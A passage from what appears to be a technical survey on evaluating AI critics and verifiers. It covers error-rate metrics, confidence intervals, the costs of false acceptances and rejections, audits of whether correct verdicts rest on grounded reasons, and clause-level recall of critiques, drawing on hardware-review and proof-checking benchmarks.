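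If the critic gives numeric scores and the labels are "correct" and "flawed", the evaluator can compute the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed response gets a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and doesn't require a cutoff. Mistral-24B gave nearly the same verdict throughout the agent tasks, but its probabilities might still have provided a useful ranking, so Naagarajan and Streif also computed the AUC using the probability it gave to "failed". The result was 0.43, no better than chance.

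If the labels are numbers too, *Spearman's rank correlation* measures how closely the critic's ranking of the responses matches the labels' ranking, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. It ignores how high or low the scores are. A critic that gives 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8 to responses labeled 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a correlation of 1, even though it gives the worst response a 3. An evaluator should therefore also report the average difference between the critic's scores and the labels.

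Mittal and Arike deleted steps from solutions and had the judges rate completeness from 0 to 4. They compared the ratings with reference scores from GPT-4.1, which saw the deleted steps, using both averages and rank correlations. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the reference scores averaged 2.17 and the judges' averages ranged from 2.91 to 3.29. The rank correlations were 0.15 to 0.33. With only 10% deleted, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the top score 95% of the time, and its correlation was about zero. So many tied scores leave almost no ranking to compare. The reference scores are weaker evidence than human ratings would be because a model gave them.

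Critics also abstain, time out or return something unreadable. If a critic judges 60 of 100 responses and is right about 54, its accuracy is 90% on those it judged and 54% overall. Publishing only the 90% rewards a critic for skipping hard cases. *VerifierBench* (2026) keeps missing decisions in the denominator and gives them no credit. *AgentProofBench* (2026) does the same with "unknown" and "error" but also counts them separately. The separate count is useful because an abstention can send the response to a person, while a wrong verdict usually won't. If software records a crash as "flawed", the critic gets credit for every flawed response it crashed on.

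### How certain the scores are

Critic 2 accepted 16 of 20 correct responses. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval for *c* of 58% to 92%, so the false rejection rate could be anywhere from 8% to 42%. The interval for *f*, based on 80 responses, runs from 70% to 87%. With 50 responses of each kind and the same accuracies, both intervals would run from 67% to 89%. The size of the smaller class limits how precise a test can be, even when the other class is large.

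When a metric has no simple formula for its confidence interval, the usual method is the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, recalculates the metric, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Related items should be drawn together as a group. Dücker and colleagues had 2,464 banking verdicts but only 24 tasks, each with a single agent's work, so they drew whole tasks. Treating the verdicts as independent would probably have made the intervals too narrow.

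Two critics tested on the same responses call for a paired comparison such as *McNemar's test*, which uses only the responses that exactly one critic gets right. DeepSeek-V3.1 detects more faulty steps than o4-mini, but by this test the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). DeepSeek-V3.1's false positive rate is nearly three times as high. Because the test compares only accuracy, it shows no difference between Critic 1, which alone is right about 16 flawed responses, and Critic 2, which alone is right about 16 correct ones.

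More labels help in choosing a judge, but in simulations by Collot and colleagues, going beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labeled responses made little difference. Resampling can't correct for wrong labels.

### Which error costs more

Two critics can have similar F1 scores and opposite faults. When Dücker and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol in their verifier, F1 on the banking tasks changed little (0.864 to 0.849). But the verifier made 92 fewer false acceptances and 155 more false rejections per run through the set. Choosing between the two requires a cost for each error:

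average cost = *p* × (1 − *f*) × cost of a false acceptance + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) × cost of a false rejection

In the 100-response example, Critic 1 makes 20 false rejections, and Critic 2 makes 4 false rejections and 16 false acceptances. Critic 1's errors therefore do less total harm whenever a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection. Critic 1 is still useless, because when so many responses are flawed and false acceptances are worse, discarding every response does the least harm and requires no critic.

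False acceptances usually hurt a system that filters many candidates more than false rejections do. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a system that submits a random accepted candidate and fails if the critic accepts none. If 20% of candidates are correct, Critic 2 rightly accepts 16% of all candidates and wrongly accepts another 16%, so the system succeeds at most 50% of the time, even with unlimited candidates. Halving the false acceptance rate raises that ceiling to 67%, while halving the false rejection rate raises it only to 53%. With a single candidate, false rejections matter more, because a wrong candidate fails whether or not the critic accepts it.

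False acceptances make up a larger share of all acceptances on hard problems. If only 1% of attempts are correct, just 4% of Critic 2's acceptances are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) therefore warns that an answer that passes only after many failed attempts is more likely to be a false acceptance.

For a critic that helps people, false rejections often matter more because most of the work it reviews may be fine. When 10% of responses are flawed, 31% of Critic 2's rejections are correct, which is below the 37.5% needed for comments to start saving time in the earlier code-review example. The extra checking may still be worthwhile if a missed flaw could injure someone.

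In training, a false acceptance rewards bad work, and a false rejection withholds a reward from good work. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the sign of J decides whether the model improves or gets worse. The balance between the two kinds of error also seems to matter. Gupta and Joshi describe a code-writing experiment in which the model scored 20.8 when the verdicts had no errors. With J fixed at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. In another code experiment, reported in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), peak reward was 0.896 with 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, and 0.878 with those rates reversed. Both differences are small, and the second comes from single training runs, so it is plausible but not settled that false acceptances do more harm in training.

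## Checking the reasons behind correct verdicts

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a C function with a security hole, a `strncpy` call that can read past the end of a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it named a different line as the cause and described the faulty one as good practice. A developer who trusted this critique would probably rewrite the wrong line and leave the hole open. The verdict would still count as correct under accuracy, kappa and balanced accuracy.

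A verdict of "flawed" is easy to get right for the wrong reason, because any objection to a flawed response leads to the correct verdict, even an objection to a part that is fine. Suppose a critic finds the real flaw in 50% of flawed responses and invents a flaw in 40% of the rest. It rejects 50% + 0.4 × 50% = 70% of flawed responses, and 20 of those 70 points are luck. In general, let *g* be the share of flawed responses in which the critic finds the real flaw, and *r* the share of the others in which it invents one. Then:

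share of flawed responses rejected = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

The second term is the luck. It is large only if the critic misses many real flaws and also invents many.

Lu and colleagues asked ten models about 114 real vulnerabilities and the patched version of each, using two prompts, and had GPT-5 compare each stated cause with the documented one. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) rested on wrong reasoning. Only 52.5% of all verdicts were correct, and guessing would get about 50%, so many of the correct ones must have been luck. In an extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions with one of the prompts but gave the right cause for under 10%.

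Readers may not notice when a correct verdict comes with a bad explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of explanations for moral judgments, found that readers' trust in an explanation depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had spotted an error in the reasoning. A correct verdict can therefore make a bad explanation look better, so evaluators need a more reliable test than a reader's impression.

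### Grounded, spurious and vague reasons

For each of the critic's correct rejections, an auditor compares the stated reason with the known flaw and gives it one of three labels from *RTLReviewBench*. A reason is *grounded* if it identifies the real flaw, at least in part. It is *spurious* if it misses the real flaw and makes a specific claim that is false or unrelated. It is *vague* if it is only a general statement such as "violates the specification".

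For the averaging function, "skips the last reading" is a grounded reason, "overwrites earlier log entries" is spurious, and "the logic is incorrect" is vague. Critique C is harder to label because it is right about the misleading description but misses the fatal bug. The auditor has to decide in advance which flaws count, and if only the fatal one does, critique C is spurious. Critique B is grounded despite its four false points, because the audit checks only whether the critic found the real flaw.

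An auditor cannot label some reasons from the response alone. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), two security experts reviewed four models' explanations of possible vulnerabilities. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of answers relied on claims the experts could not verify, such as assumptions about a function whose code was not in the excerpt. The auditor needs either to see that code as well or to have a fourth label for claims that nobody can check.

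The *strict score* gives a critic credit for a rejection only if the reason is grounded:

strict *f* = flawed responses rejected for a grounded reason / all flawed responses

Strict *f* is the share of flawed responses that the critic rejects while naming the real flaw. It replaces *f*, the critic's accuracy on flawed responses, in balanced accuracy or the harmonic mean. The accuracy on correct responses, *c*, stays the same because a critic that accepts a response has no flaw to name. Critic 1 from the previous section rejects all 80 flawed responses, so its *f* is 1. If it names the real flaw in 20 of them, its strict *f* is 0.25.

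Some evaluators report only the share of correct verdicts that have a good explanation. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for comparisons between two answers. On a set of hard cases, the share was 83.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This difference is useful, but a critic can get a high share by rejecting only the responses with the most obvious flaws. The strict score prevents this by keeping every flawed response in the denominator.

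### An audit of hardware reviews

*RTLReviewBench* applies the audit to code that describes digital circuits. It has 114 pairs of modules, each with a correct and a buggy module written to the same specification. Code-writing models produced 97 of the bugs by accident, and engineers inserted the other 17. Simulation confirmed every label. The critic sees the specification and only one of the two modules.

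The simulations needed checking as well. In six further pairs, the "buggy" module failed only because of simulator quirks, so the benchmark's main results exclude these pairs. Including them would have doubled the number of missed bugs, from 59 to 118.

The twelve models tested rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false rejection rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. In many false rejections, the critic misapplied a Verilog rule, invented a requirement that was not in the specification, or objected to legal syntax.

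The critics missed fewer mutants than model-written bugs. They rejected about 21% of the correct modules in the mutant test and 22% in the test with model-written bugs, as expected, because both tests used the same correct modules. A benchmark of mutants would therefore have made these critics look better at catching bugs, but not at recognizing correct code.

The audit covered all 1,309 correct rejections. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled each reason after seeing the specification, both modules and the simulation output, but not the critic's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements. Of the reasons, 1,234 (94%) were labeled grounded, 50 spurious and 23 vague, and 2 remained in dispute. A person checked the 50 spurious labels and confirmed 48. Half of the critics appear below.

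| Critic | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules rejected | Rejected for a grounded reason | Spurious reasons | Vague reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 100% | 97.4% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 96.5% | 92.1% | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 98.2% | 90.4% | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 73.7% | 41.2% | 12 | 23 |

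Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but identified the real bug in only 41%. It also gave all 23 vague reasons. Among the other models' reasons, 97% were grounded, so a correct rejection nearly always came with a correct explanation.

The table also shows why the strict score and the share of grounded reasons can rank models differently. All 110 of Claude Haiku 5.5's reasons were grounded, compared with 111 of 114 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Gemini 3.8 Flash has the higher strict score because it correctly explained one more bug.

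In one spurious case, the specification required a circuit to change state only on a clock signal, but the module could also reset between clock signals. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module, but they objected to a piece of syntax that the language allows, and neither mentioned the reset.

### An expert-annotated test of proof checking

The gap between verdicts and reasons was larger for mathematical proofs. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of problems ranging from undergraduate mathematics to doctoral qualifying exams. They had a model check each candidate proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied, so the set is harder than a random sample of proofs.

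Experts with doctoral-level training then read each proof and explained what was wrong with it. They marked the first *fatal* error, which invalidates the whole argument, and any *recoverable* errors before it, which a small correction would fix. Marking only the first error of any kind would often have missed the fatal one, because models often make a minor error earlier in the proof. For example, one proof that is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any curve enclosing a given area has a recoverable sign error in step 5 and a fatal error in step 9, where it assumes that a shortest curve exists.

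The grader was another model, gpt-oss-120b, which compared each critique with the experts' annotations and agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. It gave credit on a scale:

| Credit | What the critic did with a flawed proof |
|---|---|
| 1 | Found every relevant error and made no significant false claims |
| 0.75 | Found the fatal error, but missed a recoverable one or made a few minor false claims |
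| 0.5 | Rejected the proof, but missed the fatal error or made serious false claims |
| 0 | Accepted the proof |

This is more lenient than the strict score, because a critic that rejects a proof for an entirely wrong reason still gets half credit. The scores still dropped considerably. The next table gives the results for seven of the eleven critics, with their ranks by harmonic mean in parentheses.

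| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs, verdict only | Flawed proofs, reasons graded | Harmonic mean, verdict only | Harmonic mean, reasons graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 (1) | 64.9 (2) |
| GPT-5.5-high | 78.4 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 76.0 (1) | 63.6 (3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 (3) | 65.1 (1) |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 73.9 (4) | 63.3 (4) |
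| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 (9) | 47.9 (10) |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 | 55.0 (9) | 46.4 (11) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 (11) | 51.0 (9) |
| **Average of all 11** | **85.3** | **57.5** | **45.2** | **66.8** | **57.8** |

On average, grading the reasons lowered the score on flawed proofs by 12.3 points and the harmonic mean, which Kong and colleagues call balanced F1, by 9.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overtook both versions of GPT-5.5, but its lead of 0.2 points is too small to mean much on 888 proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected almost twice as many flawed proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but it lost 18 points when its reasons were graded, compared with 3 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a proof, but when it did, its reasons were usually close to the experts'.

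Readers cannot calculate the strict score from the published averages. If all of the lost 12.3 points came from rejections with half credit, then critics rejected 24.6% of the flawed proofs for the wrong reason or with serious false claims, and the strict score would average 33%. If every deduction was 0.25, then every rejection identified the main problem, and the strict score would average 57%. Publishing the number of critiques at each credit level would let readers calculate the actual score.

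There are two reasons for some caution about the grading. The grader, gpt-oss-120b, is also one of the critics, so it graded its own critiques. And under the grading instructions, a proof counts as correct only if it has no errors of either kind, so a critic gets no credit for accepting a sound proof with a trivial error.

Being good at writing proofs did not make a model a good critic overall. On 31 problems the models had also tried to solve, their proof-writing scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with their graded scores on flawed proofs, but only 0.21 with the harmonic mean. Some of the best proof writers were too strict. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs in an error analysis, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

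### Why the gaps differ in size

The average critic rejected 95.7% of the buggy hardware modules and gave a grounded reason for 90.2%, a gap of 5.5 points. Without Llama 3.3 70B, the gap would be 3.0 points. The gap for proofs was larger, at 12.3 points, even though wrong reasons received half credit. With the same half credit, the hardware gap would have been under 3 points.

The formula for lucky rejections explains much of this. A critic can make a lucky rejection only when it has missed the response's real flaw, and most of the hardware critics missed very few. GPT-4.1 raised many false alarms, rejecting 59% of correct modules, but it missed the real bug in only 11 buggy modules and rejected 9 of those for spurious reasons. Llama 3.3 70B missed the bug in 67 modules and still rejected 37 of them. Flaws in advanced proofs are much harder to find, so critics have more opportunities to reject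 a flawed proof for the wrong reason.

The four proof critics that rejected fewer than 7% of valid proofs lost between 3 and 10 points on flawed proofs when the reasons counted, while the other seven, which raised more false alarms, lost between 12 and 20. This is partly because those seven also rejected more flawed proofs and so had more points to lose.

The grading standards also differ. In the hardware audit, a critic earned full credit for even partly identifying the bug, but a proof critic lost a quarter of its credit for missing a minor slip, even if it explained the fatal error perfectly. Some of the 12.3 points therefore reflect incomplete critiques rather than wrong ones.

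Luck can account for the most correct verdicts when a critic chooses between two responses, because a guess is right half the time. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a critic chose correctly but gave a reason that did not match a reference explanation. For one critic, RRM-32B, this happened in 36.7% of correct choices on a test where it was 88.5% accurate, and in 62.4% on a test where it was 65.1% accurate. If the critic either knows the answer or guesses, luck accounts for 13% of its correct choices on the first test and 54% on the second.

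Both measured rates are higher than that, probably because two responses can differ in several ways and a critic may give a good reason that the reference leaves out. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also graded the matches. Its own rates as a critic were by far the lowest of any model, at 1.6% to 5.6%, so the rates partly measure how closely a critic's reasons resemble Gemini 3 Pro's. They can still distinguish critics with similar accuracy. On a third test, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were 74.7% and 74.1% accurate, but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct preferences had mismatched reasons, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) likewise reports that comparing critics' reasons with human ones reveals differences between leading models that accuracy misses.

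### Verdicts that contradict their explanations

Sometimes the explanation supports the opposite verdict, as it did in 15 of the 2,736 responses in the main test of *RTLReviewBench*. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave the verdict "correct" for a module that should compute the XNOR function. It then worked through the logic, found that the module computed XOR, and concluded that it was buggy.

When a critic's explanation contradicts its verdict, it makes sense to score the verdict, since that is what a program would read, and to count the contradiction separately. If the verdict is "flawed" but the explanation concludes that the response is fine, the reason should not count as grounded.

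The contradictions arose because the prompt required the verdict before the reason. A language model writes its output in order, so its explanation can't change a verdict it has already written. When the prompt required the reason first, all 15 contradictions disappeared and the final verdicts were correct.

Asking for the reason first also made some critics more accurate. The full version of the new prompt made two changes: it put the reason before the verdict, and it told the critic to trace the circuit's behavior step by step. To separate their effects, the researchers tested each change alone on the three models that had gained most from the full version. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

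| | No instruction to trace | Instruction to trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict first** | 0 (original prompt) | −1.3 |
| **Reason first** | +7.9 | +13.2 |

Tracing the logic helped only when the critic did it before giving the verdict. Most of the models that already reasoned at length before answering gained little from the new prompt.

The improvement had a drawback for some critics. With the full version, GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Asking for the reason first is a good default, but anyone who changes the order should measure both error rates again. The audit of explanations covered only the verdict-first responses, so it is unclear whether the reasons themselves became more accurate.

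An explanation can agree with its verdict and still be wrong. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that compare two responses, annotators read the explanations behind wrong verdicts without seeing the responses. In 87% of cases, they could tell from the explanation which response the model had preferred. Only 2% of the explanations pointed to the better response. Checking for contradictions therefore catches a few bad outputs, but most wrong verdicts come with explanations that agree with them.

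### Whether the reason produced the verdict

A critic can name a real flaw and still have rejected the response for some other reason. GPT-4.1's results on the matched hardware modules suggest that this is common. It named the real bug in 103 of the 114 buggy modules, but it also rejected 67 of the 114 correct ones. In at least 56 pairs (103 + 67 − 114), it therefore both identified the bug and rejected the module without it, so it might well have rejected the buggy module even if the bug had not been there. Its explanation is still true, and a programmer could use it to fix the module, but the verdict is weak evidence that the module has a bug.

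A more direct test is to repair only the flaw that the critic named and ask for a new verdict. If the response has no other flaws and the critic still rejects it, the first verdict did not depend on that flaw. The matched modules come close to this test, but the two modules in a pair can differ in more than the bug.

Another test rewords a response without changing its meaning. Lu and colleagues took 100 small programs, renamed variables, inserted code that never runs and made other changes that did not affect the programs' behavior. They then calculated F1, counting a flagged vulnerability as a miss if the stated cause was wrong. With the simpler of their two prompts, the average F1 fell by 26.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69.1 to 22.9. A critic that worked out what the code does would not be so sensitive to variable names and unused lines. Many of the correct explanations of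 the original programs therefore probably depended on superficial features.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked at the reasoning itself. In their experiments, a weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. In some conditions, the judge also read a critique of the solution by another model. Claude Opus then sorted the judges' written reasoning into four classes:

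- *Verification*: the judge does its own work, for example by tracing the code or constructing a counterexample.
- *Shortcut*: the judge repeats a claim it has read, or gives a verdict without showing any work.
- *Frame inheritance*: the judge accepts the solution's own account of the problem and checks the solution only against that.
- *Rationalization*: the judge builds an argument for a verdict that is wrong.

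Judges made false acceptances and false rejections in different ways. On the puzzles, 89% to 100% of false acceptances involved frame inheritance, while on the programming problems the two weaker judges mostly took shortcuts. False rejections usually involved rationalization. For example, one judge rejected a correct program, claiming it would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented that.

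Judges sometimes reached correct verdicts without verifying the solution. For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the reviewer described 30% to 75% of correct rejections as "lucky", meaning that the judge had not done the work needed to justify them. Another judge, gpt-oss-20b, verified the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critique to read, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. The quality of its verdicts hardly changed, so a reader who saw only the verdict scores could not tell that it had largely stopped checking.

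The audit for grounded reasons could also miss a judge that copies objections from someone else's critique without checking them. If a copied objection is true, the judge's reason is grounded. The same judge will also copy false objections when the critique contains them.

The figures for each class are rough because one model did all the labeling and no person checked a sample. Labeling errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one for gpt-oss-20b, but the exact percentages could be well off. The method also relies on what a model writes down, which may not include everything that influenced its verdict.

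### When the verdict is enough

A false reason does no direct harm if a system uses a critic only to filter responses and discards the critiques. Such a filter should be judged by how many flawed responses it accepts and how many good ones it rejects, and ordinary verdict scores measure both. Kong and colleagues evaluated their proof filter this way and reported no score for its reasons. The filter accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. Its harmonic mean on 94 held-out proofs was 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5-xhigh.

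Strict scoring could lead to the wrong choice of filter. In the table of proof critics, GPT-5.5-xhigh is slightly better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on verdicts but slightly worse when their reasons are also scored. Only the verdict comparison is relevant for filtering. Verdict scoring is also cheaper, so the same budget covers a larger test set.

Verdict scores can reveal that a critic rejects too much, as GPT-4.1 does, without anyone reading its explanations. They are less likely to reveal that a critic relies on a feature such as length. Such a critic may score well on both classes, then score worse when it filters a new model's responses.

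Reading a small random sample of reasons is a quick way to check for this problem. If 10% of a critic's correct rejections have spurious reasons, a random sample of 50 correct rejections has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of these. The sample is worth reading even when accuracy is high, because Hu and colleagues found flawed reasoning as often behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones.

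## Splitting critiques into points and measuring recall

A critic can find the main flaw in a response and still overlook several others. Its reason would count as grounded, but anyone who relied on the critique would leave the other flaws in place. *Clause-level recall* measures what share of the known flaws the critic reports. An evaluator computes it in three steps:

1. Split the reference critique into points that a reader can check separately.
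2. Decide for each point whether the critic's critique states or implies it.
3. Divide the number of points that it states or implies by the number of points in the reference critique.

The reference critique of the averaging function has four points. Critique A makes two of them (the skipped reading and the crash on an empty list), so its recall is 2/4, or 0.50. Critique B makes all four and scores 1.00. Critique C makes only one of them, the misleading description, and scores 0.25.

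All three critiques had the same verdict score, but A has higher recall than C, and most programmers would also rank A above C. B has the highest recall despite its four false points, because recall measures only how much of the reference critique's content a critique covers. False points lower clause-level precision instead.

The procedure leaves several choices to the evaluator, and the recall of critique A can range from 0.33 to 1.00 depending on them.

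### MetaCritique

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method and called it MetaCritique. GPT-4 carries out all three steps. It first writes a correct answer to the question and a reference critique of the response. It then splits both the reference critique and the critic's critique into "atomic information units", the smallest pieces of text that convey information on their own. Finally, it judges the units one at a time, explaining its reasoning before each decision. These decisions give the critique's recall, precision and F1. Any true unit counts toward precision, even if the reference critique doesn't contain it.

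To test the method, Sun and colleagues collected 100 pairs of questions and flawed answers from 16 datasets, covering question answering, reasoning, summarization and entailment (whether one statement follows from another). Each pair came with one critique by a person, two by models and a reference critique by GPT-4. The human critiques contained 3.31 points on average, the model critiques 8.10 and the reference critiques 7.02. Brief critiques are at a disadvantage under recall. When GPT-4 graded the critiques, the human ones averaged 61% recall and GPT-3.5's averaged 64%, although a slightly larger share of the human points was true.

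Two postgraduate students also made every decision by hand, and a third reviewed their work. On recall, GPT-4 agreed with them on about 85% of the points for human critiques and 87% for model critiques. Another postgraduate, who judged a random sample, agreed on 86% and 85%, so GPT-4 was about as reliable as one careful person. But a typical reference critique has seven points, so GPT-4 still makes about one wrong decision per critique. These errors may partly cancel out in an average over many critiques, but the recall of any single critique is only approximate.

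Recall alone correlated at 0.83 to 0.84 with the F1 scores calculated from the students' decisions. When GPT-4 instead rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlation was 0.39 to 0.51. This comparison favors MetaCritique, because the students judged the same units against the same reference critiques. The results show that GPT-4 can reproduce the students' scores, but not that those scores capture everything that makes a critique useful.

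The method also depends on a complete reference critique. People rated GPT-4's reference critiques 6.56 out of 7, but a reader can easily approve a critique without noticing what it leaves out. Sun and colleagues warn that recall doesn't suit creative tasks, where many suggestions may be good and nobody can list them all.

Later work kept the basic procedure but changed the size of a point, the importance of each point and the rules for a match.

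### How finely to split

*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a unit of a critique as covering exactly one flaw. Each unit gives the flaw's location, a description, a suggested revision, the criterion the response fails and the severity. Under MetaCritique's definition, the description and the suggestion could be separate units, so one flaw might count two or three times.

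Lan and colleagues used their units to build training data. Four models critiqued each response, and GPT-4 sorted the units into seven quality categories, which people had scored for severity from 1 to 5. They measured how bad a critique was by adding up the severity scores of its units. Unlike recall, this total doesn't get worse when a critique leaves out a flaw, because it counts only the faults in what the critic wrote.

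The table shows how splitting and weighting affect recall for the averaging function:

| Reference critique | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points of equal weight | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Fatal flaw split into three points | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1.00 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Misleading description split into two points | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Fatal flaw weighted 5, others weighted 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1.00 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
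| Fatal flaw only | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1.00 | 0/1 = 0 |

In the second row, the three points are that the loop stops one step early, that the total leaves out the last reading, and that the function returns the wrong average. Critique A says that the function skips the last reading, which implies all three, so its recall rises to 0.67 although the critique hasn't changed. A strict grader who wanted each point stated explicitly might credit only one of the three, and A would score 2/6, or 0.33.

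The third row splits one flaw into two points, that the description specifies a median and that the function computes a mean. This split is enough to make C look as good as A, even though C misses the fatal flaw. Splitting a flaw into several points gives it more weight, whether or not the evaluator intends that.

Written rules make the splitting more consistent. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reviews of machine-learning papers with human reviews, and used a model to split the human reviews into points. The model was told to keep two statements together if the second would make no sense without the first, or if both belonged to one argument about the same subject. Under that rule, the three points about the loop would count as one.

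*Beyond Omission* (2026), a study of how completely models answer requests in Bengali and English, uses units that a grader can assess independently. Its reviewers listed the units before any model had responded, so they could not adjust them to suit a particular model. As a practical test, two flaws are separate points if someone could fix one and leave the other in place. The crash on an empty list and the skipped reading should therefore be separate points. The early end of the loop and the wrong average should be one point, because fixing the loop fixes the average.

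### Weighting serious flaws

Equal weights treat a misleading description as seriously as a wrong result. An evaluator can instead give each point a weight:

weighted recall = total weight of the points found / total weight of all points

With a weight of 5 for the fatal flaw and 1 for each of the others, the total is 8. Critique A then scores 0.75 and C scores 0.13, which reflects their usefulness better than 0.50 and 0.25.

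The weight of 5 is arbitrary, though, and changing it can change which critic scores higher. Suppose one critic finds only the fatal flaw and another finds only the three lesser ones. With equal weights, the second critic leads by 0.75 to 0.25. With a weight of 5 on the fatal flaw, the first leads by 0.63 to 0.38, and with a weight of 3 they tie. The evaluator should therefore set the weights before seeing any scores and also publish the unweighted recall.

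Another option is to compute recall only over the essential points, as some training rewards do. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, do this for legal answers with a method called DeCE. They object to treating every claim as equally important, since a statute that governs a question matters more than a loosely related case. In their data, experts divided the reference answer to each legal question into "Required" and "Helpful" information. Recall is measured against only the required part, while precision is measured against both parts. In one example, the required part yields four criteria about expert affidavits in medical malpractice cases. A response that meets three of them has a recall of 0.75, however many of the helpful cases it cites.

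On 100 responses, the recall scores correlated with legal experts' scores at 0.80, compared with 0.69 for precision. Only one expert judged each response, so it is unclear how closely two experts would have agreed.

DeCE also has a model turn the required information into criteria. Experts revised only 11.95% of the 979 criteria, discarded 0.7% and added 2.0%. This worked much better than the model-written lists in RubricBench and CLAIMCHECK, probably because an expert had already decided what the answer needed and the model only had to restate it.

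To separate essential points from the rest, an evaluator needs to define "essential". *Beyond Omission* classes a unit as critical if leaving it out of an otherwise adequate answer would create a real safety risk, defeat the main purpose, prevent a key decision or distort the conclusion. By this definition, 348 of its 743 units are critical. For the averaging function, the point about the skipped reading is clearly critical, but the point about the misleading description is not.

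Scoring only the essential points makes the measure less sensitive. If the skipped reading is the only essential point, critiques A and B both score 1.00, although B found twice as many of the listed flaws. Yu and colleagues ran into a similar limit. The median recall of their two most thorough models was close to 1, so recall barely differed among the better half of those models' answers. Reporting recall on both the essential points and all points avoids the problem.

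### Averaging over responses

Recall over a whole test set can be computed in two ways. Suppose one response has a single flaw, which the critic finds, and another has nine, of which the critic finds three. Recall is 1.00 on the first response and 0.33 on the second, so the average over responses (the *macro-average*) is 0.67. Pooling the flaws from both responses (the *micro-average*) gives 4 out of 10, or 0.40.

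The macro-average measures how complete the critique of a typical response is, and the micro-average measures what share of all the flaws the critic catches. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which looks for limitations that scientific papers don't mention, uses a macro-average over papers. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a micro-average over the 304 flaws in 149 computer-generated videos. The 63 videos with only one flaw make up 42% of the videos but contain only 21% of the flaws, so they would count about twice as much in a macro-average.

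A macro-average is also sensitive to responses with few flaws. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of systems that check contracts against company policies, one contract violates only five policies, so missing one lowers recall on that contract by 20 percentage points. If a critic's two averages differ a lot, its recall probably varies with the number of flaws in a response. An evaluator can check this by grouping responses by their number of flaws.

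### What counts as a match

Often a critic gets only part of a point right. For example, it might say that the function crashes on some inputs without saying that the input is an empty list. Xu and colleagues call a match partial if the critic identifies at least one aspect of a flaw that has several. They compared their own critic with one that breaks the description of a video into yes-or-no questions. The totals below allow three different scores, depending on how much a partial match is worth:

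| Critic | Whole matches | Partial matches | Recall, no credit for partial | Recall, half credit | Recall, full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPhy | 191 of 304 | 37 of 304 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 125 of 304 | 39 of 304 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

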